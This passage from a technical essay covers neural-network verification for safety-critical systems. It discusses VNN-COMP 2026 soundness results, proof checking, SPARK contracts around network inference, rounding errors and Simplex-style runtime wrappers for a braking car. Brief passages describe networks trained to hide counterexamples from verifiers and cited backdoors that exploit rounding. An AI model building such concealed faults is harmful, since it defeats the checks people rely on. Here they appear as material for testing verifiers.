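The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 answers from Agate that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

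Despite the 150-point penalty, a tool that guessed "proved" whenever it was stuck would gain points if more than 94% of its guesses were right. One competitor, SobolBox, does something similar. It samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values and answers "proved" if none of them breaks the rule. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox had only two wrong answers in the main track, so a good score is no evidence that a tool is sound.

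ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, in about a second each, while α,β-CROWN failed to settle 77 of them in 100 seconds. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's makers had removed nearly all the images with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT proved only 35 instances on a benchmark with conventional image networks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's transformer proofs may all be correct, but the only evidence so far for 77 of them is its own output.

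Benchmarks with known answers expose a tool's errors even when all the tools agree. SAT ReLU uses logic puzzles already known to have a solution or not. Four tools answered all 100 instances correctly, while SuperSimple made 14 errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides 206 counterexamples in 26 networks that look robust. It trains each network to give wrong answers at certain points and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that the usual attacks miss those points. The 2026 competition used a smaller set of 60 instances, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this set, and NeuralSAT received eight.

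Vibecheck received none. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the AI coding agent Claude Code write almost all of its code over two months. It came second without a recorded error, which suggests that good verifiers will become much cheaper to build. But the competition tested only Vibecheck's answers, not its code. GNATprove checked every SPARK program that Philipp's AI agents wrote, and a verifier written by an AI agent needs the same kind of check.

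### Checking the proof, or the verifier

One solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much smaller program can check, so that the user has to trust only the checker. These proofs tend to be extremely large because they record every fact the verifier derived, including those the proof doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing the unnecessary parts. The best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The organisers of VNN-COMP hope eventually to require a proof with every "proved" answer.

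Another solution is to prove the verifier correct before using it. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for one part of the VERAPAK verifier. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with contracts. Like GNATprove, Dafny's tool passes proof obligations to a solver.

VERAPAK keeps a queue of unclassified input regions and passes them one at a time to another verifier, which the user can choose. If the answer is "unknown", VERAPAK's partitioning engine cuts the region into smaller ones, tests some points in each and adds the smaller regions to the queue. In an example with two inputs, the engine cuts a rectangle 10 wide and 8 high into four strips, and each strip into four pieces, which makes 16 pieces measuring 2.5 by 2. If a bug lost one of these pieces, VERAPAK could declare the whole rectangle safe even though the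 missing piece contained a counterexample. The Dafny proof rules this out for any number of inputs.

The proof also shows that VERAPAK always finishes. Some regions contain both inputs that produce right outputs and inputs that produce wrong ones. The chosen verifier might return "unknown" for these regions however small they become, so a program could keep dividing them forever. Davis and colleagues proved that VERAPAK's loop ends even if the verifier returns "unknown" every time.

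Davis and colleagues assume, without proof, that the verifier the user plugs in meets a contract. If it reports a region as safe, every point in the region must be safe, and if it returns a counterexample, the point must lie in the region and break the rule. GNATprove makes the same kind of assumption about code outside SPARK. The Dafny model also calculates with exact real numbers, whereas VERAPAK itself is written in Python and rounds its numbers. To check whether the two agree, they generate inputs that satisfy the model's preconditions, run the Python code on them and test the results against the postconditions.

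### Running the verifier again after retraining

Like compilation, a verifier run takes place before deployment, needs no human help once the rules exist, and can be part of an automatic build. When developers retrain an ACAS Xu network, they can check the new weights against all the same rules. At the speeds α,β-CROWN reached in 2026, all 186 instances take less than an hour on one computer.

A network has no contracts between its layers that would limit how much must be proved again after retraining, so developers usually have to repeat every proof. If they retrain only the last few layers, though, the bounds for the earlier layers remain valid and a tool could reuse them.

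The new version of the VNN-LIB format lets a rule refer to two networks, so a proof about an old network can be reused for its replacement. Suppose a verifier has proved that the old braking network never returns more than 100 metres for any image in a certain region. If it then proves that the new network's output differs from the old one's by at most 1 metre throughout that region, the new network never returns more than 101 metres there. This only helps if the two networks are that similar, and the verifier has to analyse both at once.

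A programmer fixes a compile-time error in Ada by correcting the line that the compiler rejected, but a trained network has no such line to correct when a verifier finds a counterexample. Developers can add the counterexample and similar cases to the training data and retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, however, and the network may then violate a rule that it satisfied before, so the verifier has to check all the rules again.

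The biggest difference is that a network verifier can return "unknown". An Ada compiler never does this for a legality rule, because the language's designers chose rules that a compiler can always decide. GNATprove can leave a check unproved, but then the programmer can help the solver or a reviewer can justify the check by hand. Neither remedy is available for a network, because nobody knows what most of its neurons represent. The programmer can't give the solver helpful facts about them, and a reviewer can't justify an unproved property by reading the weights.

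A developer can sometimes get a proof by giving the verifier more time or trying another verifier. Three of the VGG-16 proofs took 18 minutes and would have counted as unknown under a 10-minute limit. Retraining the network with the verifier's bounds may also help, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. The developer can also shrink the region until the proof succeeds, but the result then covers fewer of the inputs the car will encounter.

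If the answer is still "unknown", the developer must treat the rule as unproved. A search that finds no counterexample in 100 seconds is only a test, and SoundnessBench contains networks built to pass such tests even though counterexamples exist. Branch and bound may have proved the rule for most of the region by the time it stops. If the tool reports which parts remain unproved, the developer can restrict the network to the proved parts and have other software take over elsewhere. For ACAS Xu, this means comparing five measurements with known limits during flight.

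## Putting a neural network inside a SPARK program

A network in a car or an aircraft runs inside a larger program that prepares its input, calls it and acts on its output. If engineers write that program in SPARK, they can write the inference code in SPARK too and let GNATprove analyse it with the rest. Or they can call an outside library and describe its behaviour in a contract.

### Inference code in SPARK

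The inference code for a simple network consists of a few nested loops. Engineers can train the network with other software and copy the weights into the program. *Neural Network on Ada*, a hobby project, uses TensorFlow to train a network that recognizes handwritten digits and Ada to run it.

Take a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, with 5 inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. The calculation for neuron `I` in one of the middle layers might look like this:

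```ada
subtype Index  is Integer range 1 .. 50;
subtype Weight is Float range -2.0 .. 2.0;
type Vector is array (Index) of Float;
type Matrix is array (Index, Index) of Weight;
...
Sum := Bias (I);
for J in Index loop
   Sum := Sum + W (I, J) * X (J);
   pragma Loop_Invariant (abs Sum <= Float (J + 1) * 2.1 * Limit);
end loop;
Y (I) := Float'Max (0.0, Sum);
```

`X` holds the outputs of the previous layer, `W` and `Bias` hold the trained weights and constants, and the last line is ReLU. Every array access stays in bounds because `I` and `J` have the same range as the arrays. Flow analysis confirms that `Sum` has a value before the loop reads it.

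The network also needs a fixed amount of memory. Its 13,000 weights and 305 constants take up about 53 kilobytes as 32-bit floating-point numbers. GNATprove doesn't check memory use, so NVIDIA's process forbids heap allocation (requesting memory while the program runs) in any subprogram that has to return. For the same reason, it requires a separate check that the stack is large enough.

Each loop runs a fixed number of times, so the network performs the same 13,000 multiplications for every input. This helps with worst-case execution time analysis, which calculates the longest time a piece of code can take. The analysis needs an upper limit on how many times each loop runs, which can be hard to find in ordinary code. The result is the computing time C in the formula for whether a task such as `Camera` meets its deadline. However, the simple loops above are slow, and compilers that make networks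 fast rearrange such loops heavily. *From models to Implementations*, a session at the 2026 DATE conference, lists timing analysis and proof that the code matches the original model as goals, and notes that compiling for these goals requires very different techniques from compiling for speed.

### A limit on every sum

GNATprove also has to show that no sum overflows. Suppose every input lies between −1 and 1 and every weight between −2 and 2. Each product in the first layer then has a magnitude of at most 2, and a neuron adds at most 50 of them, so its sum has a magnitude of at most 100. ReLU never increases a number's magnitude, so the next layer's inputs are at most 100 and its sums at most 10,000. Each of the network's seven layers of weights, including the output layer, multiplies the limit by at most 100, so no sum exceeds 100⁷, or 10¹⁴, which is far below the largest single-precision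 number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Constants of at most 2 raise the limit by about 2%. Rounding adds only about 0.002% over all seven layers, since each operation changes its result by at most 6 parts in 100 million. `Limit` is the largest magnitude an input to the layer can have, and is at least 1. The loop invariant uses 2.1 instead of the exact value of 2 to allow for rounding. With this allowance, the final limit is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. At 20 layers the limit would exceed the largest single-precision number and this proof would fail, even though the sums in a real network would probably stay small.

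The proof uses only the range of the weights, −2 to 2. If someone replaced every weight with a random number in that range, GNATprove would prove the same checks, but the network would give worthless advice. For the same reason, developers can retrain the network and load new weights without proving the inference code again, as long as every weight is in range. A weight of 2.3 would fail its range check.

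A proof that no run-time error can occur doesn't show that the code computes a network. If the programmer writes `W (J, I)` instead of `W (I, J)`, every neuron uses the wrong weights. The program still compiles and GNATprove still proves every check, because both indexes run from 1 to 50. Ada can catch this mistake at compile time if the programmer declares separate types for a layer's neuron indexes and its input indexes. A postcondition that each output equals the right weighted sum would catch this mistake and many others.

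Such contracts are possible because a weighted sum, unlike a correct distance, has an exact definition. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* writes them in Why3, the platform GNATprove uses. The paper is part of Safe ONNX, a project to define a safer version of the ONNX file format. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the intended users include the aerospace, defence and transport industries. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise the current version's documentation, for example, for defining convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only as something that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

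The Safe ONNX project describes each operation in ordinary language, defines it mathematically and implements it. It proves in Why3 that the implementation matches the definition, then generates C code from the implementation. The only complete network in its repository is a logistic regression, equivalent to a single neuron. Slides from HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, describe a more ambitious goal of proving all the inference code of LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes digits. Proofs like these show that the code computes exactly the function defined by the weights, and they would hold even if the weights were random.

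### When the network runs in an outside library

A large image network needs a fast library, usually written in C or C++ and often running on a graphics processor. The SPARK program then contains only a declaration:

```ada
function Estimate (Picture : Image) return Float with
  Import, Convention => C,
  Global => null,
  Post   => Estimate'Result in 0.0 .. 200.0;
```

GNATprove assumes the postcondition whenever the program calls this function, as it does with any code outside SPARK. In the braking program, GNATprove can now prove the range check in `Gap := Distance (Estimate (Picture))`. If the library returns 229.7 anyway, and the engineers switched the checks off because GNATprove had proved them, the effects are unpredictable.

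GNATprove assumes more about an imported subprogram than its postcondition. According to AdaCore's *How to Write Subprogram Contracts*, it assumes by default that the subprogram always returns, that the program may call it with any arguments, and that it uses no global variables. According to NVIDIA's list of GNATprove's assumptions, the library also must not alter the picture or raise an exception missing from its contract.

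GNATprove also treats `Estimate` as a mathematical function, so it assumes that the same picture always produces the same distance. Libraries on graphics processors can break this assumption. Cordeiro and colleagues report that parallel execution makes results vary, and that one widely used library may use different convolution algorithms from run to run. The results may differ only in the last digits, but that could move an estimate across a braking threshold. The programmer can avoid the assumption by declaring `Estimate` as a procedure, which SPARK doesn't require to behave like a mathematical function.

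A contract can even mention a quantity that nobody knows how to compute. The programmer can declare a function `True_Distance` without a body, for use in proofs only, and add this to the postcondition:

```ada
abs (Estimate'Result - True_Distance (Picture)) <= 2.0
```

GNATprove can then assume that the network is accurate to 2 metres and prove facts about the braking code. This is useful because it separates mistakes in the braking code from mistakes in the network and states exactly what the code needs from the network. But since nobody can define `True_Distance`, neither a network verifier nor a run-time check can test the assumption.

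Careless postconditions of this kind can also make the proofs meaningless. If the nearest obstacle is 300 metres away, the estimate would have to be at least 298 to be accurate and at most 200 to be in range. No number satisfies both, and a solver can prove anything from a contradiction, including that the car never hits an obstacle. AdaCore warns that an impossible contract on a function may invalidate the proof of every subprogram that calls it, directly or indirectly. GNATprove inserts guards that limit the damage, but they don't catch every case. Here the programmer needs either a precondition that the obstacle is at most 200 metres away or a different requirement for distant obstacles.

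Engineers can support an assumed postcondition with a network verifier or a run-time check. A verifier can prove the output range before the car goes on sale, but the proof holds only for the current weights. For a run-time check, engineers can have the compiler test the postcondition after every call and raise an exception when it fails, or they can test the result with an ordinary `if` statement and call other code when it is out of range. With the `if` statement, GNATprove takes the range from the test, so its proof doesn't depend on the network's output being in range.

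### Translating between physical units and network inputs

A verifier's proof and a SPARK proof describe the same system in different terms. The SPARK program works with metres, metres per second and yes-or-no switches. The network usually receives normalised inputs, which are numbers scaled to a small range such as 0 to 1. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They divide the proof of a program that contains a network into three parts:

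1. The network has a certain property, stated in terms of its own inputs and outputs.
2. Any network with this property, together with the code that translates its inputs and outputs, has a corresponding property in physical units.
3. Any component with that physical property makes the whole program meet its requirement.

A network verifier can prove part 1. GNATprove can prove part 3 for requirements that fit into contracts, since this is how it normally treats a call. Neither tool covers part 2, and an engineer who does it by hand can easily get it wrong. Suppose a network controls the brakes directly and must brake at any speed from 44 to 70 metres per second. The program divides the speed by 70 before passing it to the network, so the verifier's specification should cover inputs from 0.62857 upwards. If the engineer types 0.63 instead, the proof starts at 44.1 metres per second. The SPARK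 contract still states that the network brakes from 44, so both tools report success even though braking between 44 and 44.1 is unproved.

A program might encode a yes-or-no input as 0 or 1. If engineers tell the verifier that only these two values can occur, it has to consider them separately, and the number of cases grows quickly with more such inputs. Engineers therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof for this range is still valid because it includes 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a counterexample at a value the program never uses, such as 0.97.

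The Vehicle language addresses part 2. The engineer writes the rule in physical units along with the two translations, and Vehicle's compiler generates the specification for the network verifier and exports the rule to Agda for the proof of part 3. Both proofs therefore use the same statement of the rule, and nobody has to convert 44 metres per second by hand. Vehicle's developers have used this approach to prove the safety of a simple car steered by a network.

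Vehicle exports to Agda, not SPARK, so a SPARK programmer still has to copy the proved rule into a postcondition. In the comparison by Cordeiro and colleagues, Vehicle is the only existing tool that handles the embedding gap, but it doesn't address differences between the network the verifier analyses and the code that runs.

### Contracts between the network and the rest of the car

Even when both proofs use the same units, someone has to choose a property that the network satisfies and that is strong enough for the rest of the system. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses assume-guarantee contracts for this. Each contract states what a component guarantees, assuming the other components meet their own guarantees. SPARK's preconditions and postconditions do the same for subprograms, but assume-guarantee contracts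 can also cover the physical vehicle and its behavior over time.

Their example is a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light turns red. The braking system and the vehicle guarantee that the car stops within 3 seconds whenever the network reports red. Engineers can prove this with ordinary methods, but the proof must assume a maximum speed. A car that slows down by 5 metres per second every second can stop in 3 seconds only if it is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) or less.

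The network's contract is harder to find. Păsăreanu and colleagues group labelled inputs that lie close together and have the same label. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives every input in the region the same label as the centre.

They tested this on ACAS Xu with 2,662,704 labelled inputs. The verifier proved 125 regions in which the network always gives the right advice, as defined by the label, and 52 in which it never gives one particular wrong answer. In one proved contract, the network answers "clear of conflict" for any input whose five differences from the centre (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) add up to at most 0.28. These numbers are normalised, so a SPARK program that uses the contract has to apply the same scaling.

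For the traffic light, the combined proof covers only pictures inside the proved regions. The car needs a run-time guard that detects any other picture and takes a safe action. If regions around real pictures are as small as the ones Geng and colleagues tested, the guard would trigger almost all the time. The proof also assumes that every picture in a region shows the same colour of light as the picture at its centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and consider it plausible where many examples with the same label lie close together.

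Perception contracts, which researchers developed in 2023, limit how far the network's estimate may differ from the truth, without requiring a description of the pictures. Engineers find the limit by working backwards from what the car needs to stay safe. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 90 metres to stop. If it takes a picture every 50 milliseconds, it travels 1.5 metres between pictures. Suppose the network never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, and the program brakes whenever the estimate is 93.5 metres or less. If the program doesn't brake, the obstacle is more than 91.5 metres away, so it will still be more than 90 metres away at the next picture. If the computer and the brakes act without delay, the car always stops in time.

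The contract in this example limits only overestimates, because an underestimate makes the car brake early. A less accurate network that overestimates by up to 10 metres would be just as safe if the program braked at 101.5 metres. Engineers can test the contract on pictures for which they measured the true distance with another instrument. This gives them a failure rate for those pictures but doesn't prove that the contract holds for others. The failure rate is still relevant to the proof about the car, whereas an average error over all pictures would not be.

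If a network replaces a conventional component, the old component can serve as its specification. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) applies this to a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that balances itself, by replacing one of its feedback controllers with a network. The new system's outputs must never differ from the original's by more than a constant ε. The network verifier Marabou checks the properties that involve only the network, and the proof assistant Isabelle handles the rest of the software. Attala leaves automating some translation steps between these tools to later work.

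This contract needs no new description of good behaviour, so it suits networks that imitate an existing controller to save time or memory. Someone still has to show that the robot stays upright when the network's outputs are off by as much as ε. The method doesn't help with the braking network, because no conventional program estimates distances from pictures well enough to serve as the original.

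### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most network verifiers prove facts about networks that calculate with exact real numbers, while the program in the car rounds after every operation. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The result of a long sum depends on the order of its additions, and an ONNX file doesn't specify that order.

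*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by 1 + |x|, so with exact arithmetic a larger input always gives a larger output. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof that SoftSign never decreases, though correct for exact arithmetic, therefore does not hold for the program.

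Errors this small are usually harmless, but they can matter near a limit. Attackers can also exploit them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work in which researchers built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Proofs about whole control systems have the same problem. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) points out that recent proofs in differential dynamic logic, which cover a network controller over unlimited time, assume exact arithmetic in the network.

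SPARK follows the standard rules for floating-point arithmetic, so a proof about the inference code takes rounding into account. However, the limit that rules out overflow is too loose to prove the output accurate. Near 10¹⁴, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 8 million apart, so an error estimate based on that limit would allow the output to be wrong by millions. Real networks work with much smaller numbers and errors, but proving this would require tight limits on every neuron for the particular weights.

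General software verifiers do take rounding into account, but they rarely reach a verdict on a network's code. In a 2026 update of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, eight verifiers for C programs gave a correct verdict for 11% of the problems on average, and the success rate fell quickly with size:

| Code to verify | Correct verdicts, average | Wrong verdicts, average |
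|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 numbers | 42% | 4% |
| Functions such as SoftSign | 25% | 16% |
| Small networks with a limit on how fast their output can change | 9.8% | 0% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 3% | 0% |

Besides false alarms, the wrong verdicts included ten faulty programs that PeSCo declared safe. Among the tools that made no mistakes, ESBMC had the most correct verdicts, with 162 out of 912. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. GNATprove was not among the eight tools, but it uses similar solvers, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better on a whole network.

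The same study suggests that rounding rarely changes the verdict on a small network. It translated problems from VNN-COMP into C and ran the known counterexamples on the C code. Of 208 problems with a counterexample, 206 still had one that worked. The test could not show how many proofs would fail after translation, which matters more for safety.

For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues changed how the judges treat such borderline cases. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample even if it violated the rule only after the judges relaxed its limits slightly, so one tool could prove a rule while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within the specified region, and the judges run the network on it with a fixed version of one library. If the output violates the rule exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that claimed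 a proof. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still receives full points, but the result does not count against other tools' proofs.

Using a fixed library makes the scoring fair and repeatable, but that library also rounds, so a different one could give a different answer close to a limit. For a car, engineers can leave a margin, for example by using the verifier to prove that the output never exceeds 199.9 instead of 200. If they can also show that rounding changes the output by less than 0.1, the original limit holds in the running program. Showing this requires a separate proof about the actual code and its order of operations.

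Even for a single formula, people sometimes leave this step out. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that gives an AI system a budget for statistical tests, to limit false discoveries. A Lean proof shows that the formula stays within the budget in exact arithmetic, and a SPARK proof shows that rounding can never make the remaining budget negative. The two proofs use the same formula, but no machine-checked proof connects them. The SPARK code also relies on a table of values from outside SPARK, and the program doesn't check at run time that the table meets the precondition.

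The verifier's own calculations can have rounding errors too. Marabou has a checker for its proofs, but the checker also uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a replacement that engineers can trust more, though it is slower because it calculates exactly. This removes rounding errors from the proof, but the proof still applies to a network that calculates without rounding.

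Networks that use integers avoid much of the problem. Developers can convert trained weights to 8-bit integers, often with little loss of accuracy. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so it doesn't matter how a library arranges the sums. The overflow proof also becomes simple. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384, so a neuron with 50 inputs adds up to at most 819,200, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. The program then scales each sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. An integer network would also fit NVIDIA's SPARK process, which forbids floating-point numbers.

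However, the strongest network verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, work with real numbers. Their proofs about the original network don't apply to the integer version, because conversion changes every weight slightly. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifying integer networks requires fundamentally different representations, and existing tools mostly use solvers for binary arithmetic or integer optimisation.

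## Checking a network's output at run time

Network verifiers leave many rules unproved, and nobody can write down the rule that the braking network most needs to follow. The running car therefore has to catch some of the network's failures, much as a running Ada program catches the range errors that the compiler can't. Engineers do this with a wrapper, conventional code around the network that checks its inputs and outputs and decides what reaches the brakes. When the wrapper rejects an output, the car switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have verified. For the braking car, the fallback is to brake to a stop.

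### Three things a wrapper can check

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). It covers 10 metres in the half second it takes to react, then another 40 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 50 metres to stop. A lorry has broken down 52 metres ahead, but the network's estimate of the distance is 120 metres.

A range check tests only whether the output is a valid value. It rejects 230, and it should also reject "not a number", the special value floating-point arithmetic produces for zero divided by zero. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls such tests reasonableness checks. But 120 metres is a valid distance, so the check accepts it and the car drives on.

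A cross-check compares the network's output with an independent measurement. The car's radar reads 52 metres with an error of at most 2 metres, so the network's output of 120 metres must be wrong, and the wrapper rejects it.

A recoverability check tests whether the fallback could still keep the car safe after the car acts on the output. The radar reading means the lorry is at least 50 metres away, which is exactly the distance the car needs. If the car drives on even for a moment, braking may no longer prevent a collision, so the wrapper brakes immediately.

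The three checks can give different results:

| Speed | Radar | Network | Range check | Cross-check | Recoverability check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 52 m | 120 m | Accepts | Rejects | Brakes |
| 20 m/s | 150 m | 190 m | Accepts | Rejects | Drives on |
| 25 m/s | 60 m | 60 m | Accepts | Accepts | Brakes |

The network is wrong in the second row, but the car has plenty of room. The third row is dangerous even though the network is right, because the car needs 75 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. The cross-check misses this danger because it ignores the speed.

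### The Simplex architecture

The recoverability check comes from Lui Sha, whose 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the Simplex architecture. Simplex switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. According to Crenshaw (2008), this gives the system the features of the first and the safety of the second.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but verified code prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final answer is therefore always correct, whether the first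 attempt comes from a program or a person.

This works because a sorted list is easy to check. A distance estimated from a picture is harder to check, so Simplex checks the state of the vehicle instead of the correctness of the output. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make the system unstable and accept every other command without proof that it is correct. Engineers then have to specify where the car can safely be and how fast it can safely go there, but not what a lorry looks like.

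A Simplex system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The primary controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system will be in if it carries out the proposal until the next check.
3. The monitor tests whether that state lies in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on.
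4. If it does, the proposal goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes control.

The switch has to happen before the system leaves the recoverable region, usually well before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, when it hasn't hit anything yet but no controller can prevent the crash.

For a car that brakes in a straight line, engineers can calculate the recoverable region by hand. For more complicated systems, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions that prove the system can't get from the region into danger while the fallback is in control. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback at run time. Auto GCAS, which prevents F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, continually projects the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls its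 wings level and pulls up. When that path would come too close to the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The unverified controller in that case was a human, but the Boeing 777 applies the idea to software. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs better than its secondary controller. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits the older control laws can handle.

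Designers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. If they return it immediately, the system may switch back and forth rapidly. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

### A neural network on a real robot

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied Simplex to robots and vehicles that rely on deep learning. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how well the guarantee holds in practice. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Its fallback was a simple steering rule in two versions, and the researchers calculated in advance the positions and headings from which each version could bring the robot back safely.

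The monitor ran every 0.05 seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs, Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, although the monitor predicted only one cycle ahead. These simulations used the same equations of motion as the proof. The results changed when the wheels could slip:

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Largest deviation, simulation with wheel slip | Largest deviation, real robot |
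|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for a robot that responds instantly and never slips but, like Ariane 5's overflow analysis, it did not fit the machine that ran the software. Predicting further ahead fixed the problem, but Jäger and colleagues found by experiment how far ahead to predict, so the real robot's safety depends on tests as well as the proof. They suggest including slip and delays in the equations.

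A neural network trained to imitate a human operator then steered the robot along an urban test track. With a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in all three runs, and the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so such a wrapper can run on an ordinary computer.

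### The braking wrapper in SPARK

The recoverability check for the braking car fits into a few lines of SPARK:

```ada
type Action is (Drive, Brake);

function Must_Brake (Radar : Distance; Speed : Speed_Range) return Boolean is
  (Integer (Radar) - 2 <            -- the nearest the obstacle can be
     (Speed + 1) / 2                -- half a second to react
     + (Speed * Speed + 9) / 10     -- braking
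     + (Speed + 19) / 20);          -- 50 ms until the next check

function Command
  (Estimate : Float; Radar : Distance; Speed : Speed_Range) return Action
with Post => (if Must_Brake (Radar, Speed) then Command'Result = Brake);
```

The added 1, 9 and 19 make each division round up. At 20 metres per second, the right-hand side is 10 + 40 + 1 = 51. The radar reading of 52 means the lorry is at least 50 metres away, and since 50 is less than 51, the car brakes. With a reading of 53, the lorry would be at least 51 metres away, so the car could drive another metre before the next check and still have the 50 metres it needs. The same argument applies at every check, so the car always stops in time if the obstacle stands still and the car doesn't accelerate between checks.

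GNATprove can prove that these calculations never overflow and that `Command` returns `Brake` whenever `Must_Brake` is true. `Estimate`, the network's output, doesn't appear in the postcondition, so the proof covers every valid number the network might return. Unlike a contract that assumes the network is accurate to 2 metres, this one doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. The body of `Command` can still use the estimate to brake earlier, for instance to slow down gently or stop for something the radar has missed.

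The radar's 2-metre error bound remains an assumption. GNATprove treats `Radar` as a whole number from 0 to 200, and nothing in the program connects it to a lorry, so engineers have to support the bound with measurements and knowledge of how the radar works. They also assume that the speed reading is never too low and that the car slows down by 5 metres per second every second. If a wet road allows only 3, the car needs 77 metres to stop from the same speed, and the wrapper brakes far too late without violating its contract.

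Sha lists three further properties that engineers must verify:

- **Protection:** Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the wrapper or the fallback. A network library written in C could overwrite their memory, so it should run in a separate partition that the hardware enforces.
- **Timeliness:** The wrapper and the fallback must run on time even if the network doesn't. Engineers can give their tasks a higher priority than the network's and use the response-time formula to check the deadlines.
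- **Fault tolerance:** The fallback must work correctly despite every fault that the engineers have decided to allow for.

### When safety does not depend on the network

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a wrapper's guarantee to hold regardless of what proposes the actions.

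First, the wrapper has no bypass. A proposal reaches the brakes or the engine only if it passes the wrapper's checks; otherwise the fallback takes over. A rule that skips the radar check whenever the network outputs 99% confidence would be a bypass, because a faulty network can also output high confidence.

Engineers must also certify the fallback before deployment by showing that it keeps the system safe when it takes over in any state that the permitted actions can lead to.

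Finally, the wrapper must permit only actions from which the fallback could recover. Suppose the braking car can brake, hold its speed, or accelerate by 3 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second with a radar reading of 53 metres, it may brake or hold its speed. Accelerating until the next check would raise the distance it needs to 51.7 metres, and the lorry might be only 51 metres away, so the wrapper must exclude acceleration.

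Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible network, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action. The wrapper blocks every unsafe proposal, whatever the network, as long as the set contains only safe actions. If the set contains an unsafe action, some network will propose it, either by accident or because it was designed to.

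They also bound the chance of an accident over a whole journey:

*chance of an accident ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η*

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the wrapper's estimate, for example because the radar is wrong by more than 2 metres. εₜ is the chance that the wrapper calculates the wrong set at check t, and η is the chance that the fallback's certificate does not hold. The braking wrapper's calculation is deterministic and GNATprove can check it, so every εₜ is zero and only Γ and η remain.

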